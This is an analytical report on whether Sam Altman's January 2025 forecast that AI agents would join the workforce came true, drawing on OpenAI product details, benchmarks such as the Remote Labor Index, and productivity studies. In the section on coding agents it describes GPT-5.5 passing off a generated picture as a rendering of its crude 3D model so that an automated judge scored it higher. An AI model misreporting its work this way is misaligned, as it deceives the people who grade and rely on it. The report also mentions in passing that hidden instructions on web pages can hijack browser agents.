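# Sam Altman's January 2025 prediction that AI agents would join the workforce

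## What Altman predicted and how it can be judged

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a post called *Reflections* on his personal blog on 5 January 2025. He wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do), that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that the company was beginning to aim at superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out the steps towards it with software tools, instead of only answering a question. A browser agent such as OpenAI's Operator clicks and types on websites, and a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex edits and runs code.

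A year later, people were still quoting Altman's line about the workforce, some as an example of a failed forecast. Whether it failed depends on what it claimed, which takes some care to determine.

### The post

Most of *Reflections* is a memoir. ChatGPT had just turned two, and Altman looked back on its launch, his firing by OpenAI's board in November 2023, and its growth since then from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. The predictions take up two short paragraphs near the end.

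News coverage dates the post to either 5 or 6 January, and both dates are right. The timestamp in Altman's blog feed (2025) is 01:37 UTC on 6 January, which was late afternoon on 5 January in California.

OpenAI's recent progress helps to explain Altman's confidence. He opens the post by announcing a move to models "that can do complex reasoning". OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, that December. These are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Later in January, Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said that the step from o1 to o3 had taken three months and that the next model was already in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is already training o4 and expects "another big jump in capabilities"*. But on 21 January Weil was still describing agents as something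 OpenAI was "just on the verge" of. Altman was therefore extrapolating from fast progress in models to a kind of product that his company did not yet sell.

### The wording

Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce' and ...".

Altman's sentence is a hedged statement of belief, since "we believe" comes before "may" and "may" governs both verbs. Retellings tend to drop the hedge. VentureBeat (2025) quoted the sentence correctly a day later, but the subheading above it said that agents "will join the workforce this year". A year later, The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* said Altman had written that he "expected" such agents in 2025, and called him overly optimistic. Expecting something means thinking it more likely than not, which "may" doesn't imply.

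The word "first" also makes the prediction easier to fulfill, since a handful of agents in a single trade at a few firms could be enough. The agents can come from any company, so a rival's product counts as much as one of OpenAI's. Altman put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, which shows that he meant it as a figure of speech, not as a claim that companies would put software on the payroll.

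The second half of the sentence is harder to interpret as a modest claim. "Materially" means by enough to matter, and accountants call something "material" if it is large enough to affect an investor's decision. "Output" is what a firm produces and sells, not how busy its staff or software are. If an agent writes ten times as much code but the company keeps selling the same product at the same pace, the company's output has not changed.

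Altman did not predict job losses here. VentureBeat's reporter, openly "reading between the lines", took the sentence to mean that companies could soon "augment or even replace" staff. Replacing staff is one way to raise output per worker, but the prediction would be equally true of a firm that kept all its staff and produced more, so layoff figures for 2025 are weak evidence for or against it.

### What kind of worker

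Altman had already imagined an "AI office worker" that would take requests in plain language in April 2022, when he wrote about OpenAI's picture generator DALL·E 2. What he had in mind by 2025 has to be inferred from other things he and his colleagues said around that time.

Bloomberg published a long interview with Altman on the same day as the post. Asked what would count as AGI, he said that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if a company could take it on as a remote worker and get a first-rate software engineer (reproduced in Keegan 2025, *Altman*). Since he treated that as AGI or close to it, the agents he thought might arrive within months must have been less capable.

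Five weeks later, in a post called *Three Observations*, Altman described this more limited kind of agent. He wrote that OpenAI was starting to release agents that would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He asked readers to picture a software engineering agent that could, in time, do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would have no big new ideas, would need a lot of human supervision, and would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". He called it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" and asked readers to imagine a million of them. The word "eventually" appears twice in this passage. He also wrote that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with any interpretation in which agents transform office life by December.

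Weil gave more modest examples. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reported that he told Davos 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. He was certain of this, saying "no question". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) reported that he repeated the forecast without a hedge in March, adding that people would soon ask how many agents they could have "off solving problems" for them. OpenAI thus predicted confidently that agents would run errands but only tentatively that they would join the workforce, and it is easy to see how the public came to hear the second prediction as confident too.

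By June Altman was treating the matter as settled. He wrote in another post that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Fortune (2025) reported that he also compared AI, on a conference panel, to "an intern that can work for a couple of hours", which is a good deal less capable than the junior engineer described in the February post. The critic Cal Newport read the original prediction as a much stronger claim. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he argues that Altman "meant it" and envisioned people assigning projects to an agent as they would to a human employee. The February post gives that reading some support as a description of where agents were heading, but much less as a promise for 2025.

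### What counts as AGI

Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". That understanding is presumably the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding because it requires both autonomy and better-than-human performance across most of the economy.

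Altman himself did not hold closely to the definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most paid work. In the Bloomberg interview he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that OpenAI had drawn up five levels of progress, each of which somebody would call AGI, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* (2025) reported. In *Three Observations* he set a lower bar, a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Time's coverage of the post also gave a financial definition. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, AGI reportedly meant a system capable of generating the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had been reached.

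Outside the company, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, weight each at 10%, and test models on them. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They reject the profit test because the iPhone also earned billions without being intelligent, and they use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. They call the step beyond AGI superintelligence, which they define, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

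Whether current systems count as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they already are AGI, because they beat a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, against five families of definition. The family that looks only at task performance supported the claim, and three others did not. The economic family gave no verdict because evidence that AI was substituting for labour was lacking. One author did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves less weight than the spread of results. OpenAI's charter belongs with the economic family, since it measures AGI by paid work. The AGI claim and the workforce claim are therefore more closely tied than the post suggests, because evidence about agents in jobs is also evidence about how far off AGI in OpenAI's own sense was.

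### Four claims, and what would sink them

The passage contains four separate claims: that agents would join the workforce in 2025, that they would materially change company output that year, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that it was turning towards superintelligence.

Each of the first two claims has a weak reading, which is the least its words can fairly mean, and a strong reading, which is the most. The cutoff for both is 31 December 2025. Evidence published in 2026 counts if it describes what agents were doing in 2025, but a product released in 2026 does not.

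| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents join the workforce | Some companies regularly hand agents multi-step work they would otherwise pay people to do, and use the results. Fails if agents got no further than trials, demonstrations and personal errands. | Agents can take whole assignments in several kinds of office work, with about the supervision a junior employee needs. Fails if they botch most realistic assignments, or do well in only one occupation. |
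| Agents materially change company output | A few identifiable companies deliver clearly more, or clearly different, products because of agents. Fails if the only evidence is activity, such as code written or hours of software running. | The change is large enough to show up across companies in general. Fails if most firms report no effect and the output figures show no shift that agents explain. |

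Either claim could hold without the other. Agents might do real work that people then check and redo, which would meet the first claim but not the second. A clumsy tool that nobody would mistake for a colleague might still let a firm ship twice as much. The word "first" and the quotation marks around "join the workforce" support the weak reading of the workforce claim. "Materially" supports a stronger reading of the output claim, as does the plural "companies", because a good account from one start-up would not be enough.

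The last two claims have no deadline. The claim about AGI concerns what OpenAI knew in January 2025, which outsiders can judge only by what the company later built. The closest Altman came to giving a date was his remark in the Bloomberg interview that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. The claim about superintelligence describes OpenAI's intentions, which can be judged by where the company put its people and money.

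### What the hedge does

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, observed that pundits can seem to make bold predictions without committing to them, by attaching vague qualifiers to dramatic scenarios. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that scoring forecasts requires explicit probabilities, well-defined outcomes and a time frame. Altman's sentence gives a time frame but no probability, and the table above is an attempt to define the outcomes.

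The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, depends heavily on what probability "may" stands for. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If "may" meant 30%, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if the event does not happen and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does. If "may" meant 80%, the score is 0.64 if the event does not happen and 0.04 if it does.

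| What "may" meant | Score if the event fails | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Altman's words are the same in every row, so his grade depends mostly on which row the grader picks.

There is some evidence on which rows are reasonable. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz, which he describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, that asked people to put numbers on phrases of this kind. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculates that among 5,174 respondents the median for "may happen" was 40%, and the middle four-fifths of answers ran from 20% to 60%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes a table pooled from older studies that puts "may" at almost exactly 50%. On these figures, 80% is too high for "may". But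 the quiz respondents judged the phrase without context, and a reader might well assume that the head of the leading AI company, discussing his own industry, would not bring up a 30% chance unprompted.

A defender of Altman who excuses a miss by saying that "may" only meant 30% is also saying that Altman thought the prediction would probably fail, so he would deserve little credit if it came true. Because the prediction combined two claims, its overall probability could be that low even if he thought each claim was more likely. If he gave agents a 60% chance of joining the workforce, and a 50% chance of changing company output once they had, the chance of both was 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

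Even if Altman had given a probability, one year's result could not prove him right or wrong. Wharton Leadership Center's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* illustrates this with a forecast that gave a law a 25% chance of being upheld. A single outcome cannot show that 25% was a mistake. Brier scores are meaningful only when averaged over many forecasts, and Altman's prediction is a single sentence. The evidence from 2025 can still settle whether the events he predicted happened.

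## Did AI agents do a worker's job in 2025?

OpenAI released three agents in 2025 that are relevant to Altman's prediction. Operator and its successor, ChatGPT agent, were browser agents meant for errands and general office work. Codex, a coding agent, came much closer to doing a worker's job than the other two.

### How the agents worked

Operator ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to use the buttons, menus and text fields people see on a screen. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot of the browser, reasons in words about what to do next, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It then receives a new screenshot and repeats these steps until it judges that the task is finished or that it needs the user.

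Operator often needed its user to step in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand over the browser when a site wanted a password or payment details. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites, and it refused bank transactions. OpenAI had good reasons for these rules, since a mistaken purchase is hard to undo and a malicious web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. But the rules meant that Operator's user often had to be present during the work, whereas a manager can check a junior employee's work after it is finished.

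Codex could work on a programming task without anyone present. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a programmer types a task and the agent works on it in an isolated cloud environment that holds a copy of the project's code. The agent reads and edits files and runs the project's tests, usually for between one and 30 minutes, then returns its edits with a record of the commands it ran and the test results. The programmer can ask for changes, discard the work, or turn it into a pull request, the usual way to propose a change for colleagues to review. The original code doesn't change until a person accepts the edits, and OpenAI called it "essential" that users review all of them by hand.

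| Agent | Launch in 2025 | Who could use it | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January | US subscribers to the Pro plan ($200 a month) | Trouble with slideshows and calendars |
| Codex | 16 May | Pro, Business and Enterprise plans; Plus ($20 a month) from 3 June | No internet access; no way to correct it mid-task |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Pro, Plus and Team plans; Enterprise and Edu from 8 August | 400 messages a month on Pro, 40 on other plans |

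ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a command line, a faster text-only browser and links to apps such as Gmail. When it launched, OpenAI announced that Operator's site would close within weeks, so Operator lasted little more than half a year as a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a limit of 40 messages a month for most customers, or about two per working day, though users could buy more. This limit suggests that OpenAI expected most customers to hand over little work.

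OpenAI's own launch scores for Operator were well below human level. The model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops and forums, it scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. OpenAI also ran a few sample requests ten times each. The agent put a grocery list into a to-do app correctly every time, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle only three times. It found a London concert hall that met a given specification eight times in ten when the prompt spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's search filters, but only three times in ten without that help.

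### Who used them

ChatGPT agent was popular at first. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025) reported that unexpected demand had delayed access for Plus and Team customers. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the product, reported that the agent had four million paying weekly users at its peak around launch, about 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT, and fewer than one million a few months later.

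OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly active users to use the agent. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users, so taken literally the goal was 68 million people. That was almost twice the number of paying users, and only they could use the agent. If the goal meant 10% of paying users, the agent reached it at launch, but the share then fell below 3%. Over the same months, OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

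The Information's source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent had problems with speed, reliability and security, and that OpenAI turned to narrower agents, such as one for shopping research. Employers usually know what to do with a capable office worker, so people's uncertainty about the agent is some evidence that it couldn't do such a worker's job.

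Codex kept growing, passing five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reaching roughly eight million by mid-July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that breaks an office assignment into steps and can work for hours producing spreadsheets, slides and documents. Less than two weeks later the two products together had more than 10 million weekly users. ChatGPT Work is much closer than Operator to the coworker Altman had described, but it launched more than six months after the end of 2025, too late to count toward his prediction.

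Weekly-user figures are a poor measure of work because someone who tries an agent once that week counts the same as someone who delegates half their job to it. The 10 million figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and it doesn't separate paying customers from others or show how many people come back. ChatGPT agent's peak of four million would have looked like a success on its own.

The workforce claim depends on whether companies gave agents work and used the results. OpenAI's launch post for Codex is more informative about this than the user counts, although it is promotional and describes customers OpenAI chose. The software company Temporal was using Codex to debug problems, write tests and restructure large bodies of code. Superhuman, which makes an email app, used it for small repetitive jobs and let product managers make minor code changes, with an engineer needed only to review them. OpenAI's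 own engineers gave it dull work that programmers are otherwise paid to do, such as renaming and writing tests.

### Tests of whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested whether agents could complete entire freelance jobs. It used 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis, and half of them had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. Each agent got the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compared its work on each project with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which a majority of the three judged the agent's work at least as good, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

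| Agent | When published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | 20.8% |
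| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 21.3% |

ChatGPT agent's score amounts to about three projects, which together had cost $520 of the nearly $144,000 total for all projects. The ranking of the 2025 agents means little because only about four projects separated the best from the worst. Many failures were crude. Evaluators marked 36% of deliverables as incomplete and 18% as having corrupted files. One typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

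Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported that the same ChatGPT agent matched or beat human experts in roughly half of cases on an in-house test of knowledge work. Both results could be accurate, because the tests covered different work. OpenAI's examples, such as analyzing a company's competitors or building a loan repayment schedule, consist mostly of text and numbers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that agents did relatively well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. But the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D work, which agents did very badly.

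The index is unfair to agents in an important way. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming (the part of software that users don't see) because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web-based platform, so the test omits much of the work that agents did best in 2025. It also gives agents no human feedback while they work, whereas the strong reading of Altman's claim allows as much supervision as a junior employee gets. On the other hand, the index excludes jobs that require talking to a client or working in a team, and most office workers do both. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession. Low scores are easier to interpret, because an agent that fails when someone has already written the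 brief and gathered the files is unlikely to do better in a job where it must do both itself.

Another test, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), does include colleagues. It simulates a software company with its own code store, shared files and chat system. A language model plays the other employees, whom the agent sometimes has to message for information. The 175 tasks come from software engineering, project management, finance and other office work. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, fully completed 30.3% of them.

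Its score with partial credit was 39.3%. An agent scores 1 for a task it finishes, and half the fraction of points it earned for a task it doesn't. If *f* is the average fraction of points on unfinished tasks, then 0.303 + 0.697 × 0.5 × *f* = 0.393, so *f* is about 0.26. When the agent failed, a person who took over would usually have had most of the task left to do. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about whole jobs from these results, since they didn't cover every task in any occupation.

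Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen about eightfold, and Scale Labs lists the current leaders. Part of the increase comes from a better test setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer agents get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticizes the work before it is submitted. Some of the 2025 agents might have done better under these conditions. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored only 2.5%, so results at the end of the year were about the same as in October.

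### Why coding agents did better

A popular explanation is that programmers can write tests that automatically check whether code behaves correctly. No comparable test exists for a floor plan or an advertisement.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If tests catch 90% of its mistakes and it fixes every one they catch, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't, but the benefit of catching them is large under most assumptions.

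Tests helped Codex both in training and in use. OpenAI trained its model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at practice tasks, and the model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed. It could then do the same on a customer's code. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, traced many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that couldn't verify their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found that adding the critic agent improved results, as one would expect if trouble checking their work was the main thing holding agents back. It also built an automated judge for the projects, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering of its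 crude 3D model, which an AI judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

Current scores also fit the explanation, but only roughly, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. On the Scale Labs leaderboards, the best agents solve 99% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, which grades code by running tests. They score about 59% on restructuring existing code and 67% on writing tests.

But checking can't fully explain which tasks agents complete. Some of the few successes on the Remote Labor Index were logos and sound effects, which no program can mark as right or wrong. It also isn't enough for an examiner to be able to check the result, because that doesn't help the agent while it is working. Xu and colleagues graded most of their tasks by program. The tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, all have verifiable outcomes, and the best agent in 2026 passes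 45.9% of them.

Browser agents also had trouble operating the screen. In Newport's example, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. A fresh screenshot after each attempt should have shown it the failure, so the problem was probably that it couldn't work the menu. Mistakes in code also do less harm, because someone can reject a bad edit while it is still in a copy, whereas a bad purchase has already gone through. OpenAI could therefore leave Codex alone for half an hour but had to make Operator stop and ask the user.

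### The verdicts

Altman said as early as June 2025, in his post *The Gentle Singularity*, that agents doing "real cognitive work" had arrived. Codex was then a few weeks old and ChatGPT agent hadn't launched, so coding was the best example he had. His claim was fair for coding, but it was about what agents could do, which is a weaker claim than saying that companies had put them to work.

Newport judges the year a failure, and his main complaint is that nothing like Codex or Claude Code (the coding agent of OpenAI's rival Anthropic) appeared for other kinds of work. He is right about that, so the prediction fails on the strong reading, which requires agents to handle whole assignments in several occupations. But he describes these two coding agents as achievements of "previous years", and Codex, in the form he means, launched in May 2025. When Codex is counted as a 2025 product, the prediction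 holds on the weak reading, because some companies were regularly giving agents programming work and using the results.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that agents would be "endlessly hyped" that year but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". That summer, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), he concluded that he had been right, and for browser agents he clearly was. But both forecasts were hedged, Altman's with "may" and "first" and Marcus's with the exception for narrow use cases, so both came true if programming counts as a narrow use case.

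Marcus also made a bolder claim, that language models would probably never provide the basis for reliable agents, because they imitate the words people use in a task without understanding it. Newport presents Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as implicitly agreeing. Karpathy had said on a podcast that the industry was making "overpredictions" and that this was really the "Decade of the Agent". But that phrase suggests he expects agents to work eventually, while Marcus doubts that agents built on language models ever will work reliably. So far the evidence favors Karpathy. Agents built on language models still fail most freelance projects, but in about a year they went from completing one in 40 to completing one in five.

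## Did AI agents change what companies produced in 2025?

Agents probably changed what some software makers produced in 2025, but there is little sign that they changed the output of companies in general. The question is hard to settle because researchers rarely measure agent use and company output together. They measure related things, such as how long agents run, what managers believe or how much code programmers finish, and these can all change a lot while a company sells the same things as before.

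### Usage figures

The weakest evidence comes from the companies that sell agents. The millions of weekly Codex users show only that people opened the tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI with outside economists, counts tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. It reports that "output has grown rapidly", with the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generating 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But output tokens measure only how much text the model produced, so the count rises when an agent redrafts the same contract, even though the lawyer still has only one contract.

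OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of people at client organizations who used Codex for something other than software development rose 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, so the August number was about half of one percent of the June number. Other companies sold agents too, but if theirs were used in a similar way, agents contributed very little outside programming for most of 2025.

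### What managers and companies reported

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people at all levels of their organizations between 25 June and 29 July 2025. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% said their organization was scaling agents, meaning it was expanding their use in at least one business function, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as marketing or human resources. The share was much higher in the technology industry, where 24% reported scaling them in software engineering, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*.

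Only 39% of respondents said that AI had affected their organization's operating profit at all, and most of those put its contribution below 5%. The question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, so the share who would have credited agents must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, concluded in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that most consumers were not using AI as an agent. In its US poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, and 32% had got help with writing.

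McKinsey repeated its survey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that the share of organizations scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40% among those with more than $1 billion in revenue and had stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The share reporting any effect of AI on profit was essentially unchanged at 37%. If agents were adding much to profits, that share would probably have risen at least a little as more large organizations scaled them.

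Profit does not measure output, though, because a firm can produce more and lose the benefit to lower prices or to its AI bill. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI. Nearly a third of respondents to the 2026 survey said their organization had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the software itself with coding agents. This changes what those firms produce, but the software is for their own use, and some of the decisions must date from 2026.

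The surveys are also a reason to distrust managers' expectations. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but according to Tinkoff and colleagues, only about half that share reported a decline when the year was over.

Companies' announcements need similar caution. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that an emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. Klarna kept the assistant, so the original claim had some basis. But the figure of 700 is an estimate of labor saved, based on the assumption that an AI's answer is as good as a person's, and the drop in quality undermined that assumption. The assistant also predates 2025, so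 it would be poor evidence for Altman's prediction even if quality hadn't fallen.

### What happened to the code

The economist Suproteem Sarkar used records of programmers' work, rather than opinions, to study companies after the agent built into the code editor Cursor became the default way of using it. The trade publication LeadDev reported in November 2025 that the study compared 24 organizations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. Weekly merges, which are changes accepted into a team's main body of code, rose by more than a quarter. LeadDev also reports a 39% increase in merged pull requests and doesn't explain why the two figures differ, but either would be a large effect.

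Merges are better evidence than lines of code because someone has accepted the change. Sarkar also found no significant rise in reverts, where a team undoes a change soon after accepting it, so the extra code was apparently not junk. The main weakness is the comparison group, which had only eight companies. Firms that chose to adopt an agent may also have been about to speed up anyway.

Code that isn't quickly reverted can still cause problems that take time to fix later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't, before and after adoption. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the projects using Cursor moved faster in the first two months, but over time their code grew more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers.

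Companies and workers that choose to adopt AI can differ from those that don't, and a randomized trial addresses this problem. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well. It randomly allowed AI tools on some of the 246 tasks they brought and forbade them on the others. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

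This is the best reason to discount the 80% of McKinsey's 2026 respondents who said AI had improved their own productivity, but it is weaker evidence about agents in 2025. Most of the developers used Cursor with models from late 2024 or early 2025, before Codex launched, and 44% of them had never used Cursor before. They were also experts in their own code, so an AI had less to add. Time per task also doesn't capture a benefit of later agents such as Codex, which let a developer hand off one task and start on another.

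METR tried to update the result with later tools. According to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, the new estimates couldn't reliably establish how much developers were gaining. The estimates were unreliable because developers chose which tasks to submit. If they hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, the trial misses the cases where AI helps most and understates the benefit. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay to avoid this problem.

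### From code to products

The study most relevant to Altman's claim, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks software from coding to release. It matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use, and estimated how much each generation of tools increased commits, which are saved changes to code. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

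The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the work people still have to do. Someone must review the changes and launch the product, and agents had not sped up those steps nearly as much. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the researchers did not calculate a release effect for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues put a number on the bottleneck. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula that economists use for this, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H* given equal weight and both starting at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output

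*Y* = (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises by about 24%, to 1.24. However much *A* rises, *Y* never exceeds 1.26. Beyond a certain point, more agent work adds almost nothing until people do their part faster or agents take it over.

The same researchers looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps, which began in early 2025 according to MIT Sloan. Total app use did not increase. Whether output grew therefore depends on whether it is measured by the number of apps released or by how much people use them.

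National productivity statistics can't confirm or refute the claim, because they combine every cause of growth and the plausible effect of agents in 2025 is too small to detect in them. Suppose 2% of a country's workers write software, half of them use agents, and those who do produce 30% more. National output then rises by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Productivity growth commonly varies by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

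### OpenAI as a test case

If agents had transformed any company in 2025, OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. Its staff know the models well, can use them without limit, and constantly share tips. Johnston and colleagues call the company "an unusually favorable environment for agentic AI".

Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, and ChatGPT remained the default tool for work. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex, but research staff moved later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog,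 interpreted the report as showing that agentic engineering took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it had almost everywhere else.

Until June 2026, according to the same report, agents across the research organization ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 "agent-workdays" of eight hours each for every day of human labor. Fortune (2026) presented the figure as a striking detail about how AI was speeding up OpenAI's research.

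According to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), this figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday, summed across agents running in parallel and the helpers they start. That isn't equivalent to three extra researchers for every human one. If a researcher sets ten agents on the same bug for two and a half hours each and keeps the one fix that works, the researcher has used 25 agent-hours, or more than three agent-workdays, to get that fix.

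OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments as Codex use grew, but the company notes that it also had much more computing power. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a follow-up that November, OpenAI listed agent usage under "Inputs" and reserved "Outputs" for measures such as experiments and lines of code changed. Even those outputs are only distantly related to what an OpenAI customer would notice.

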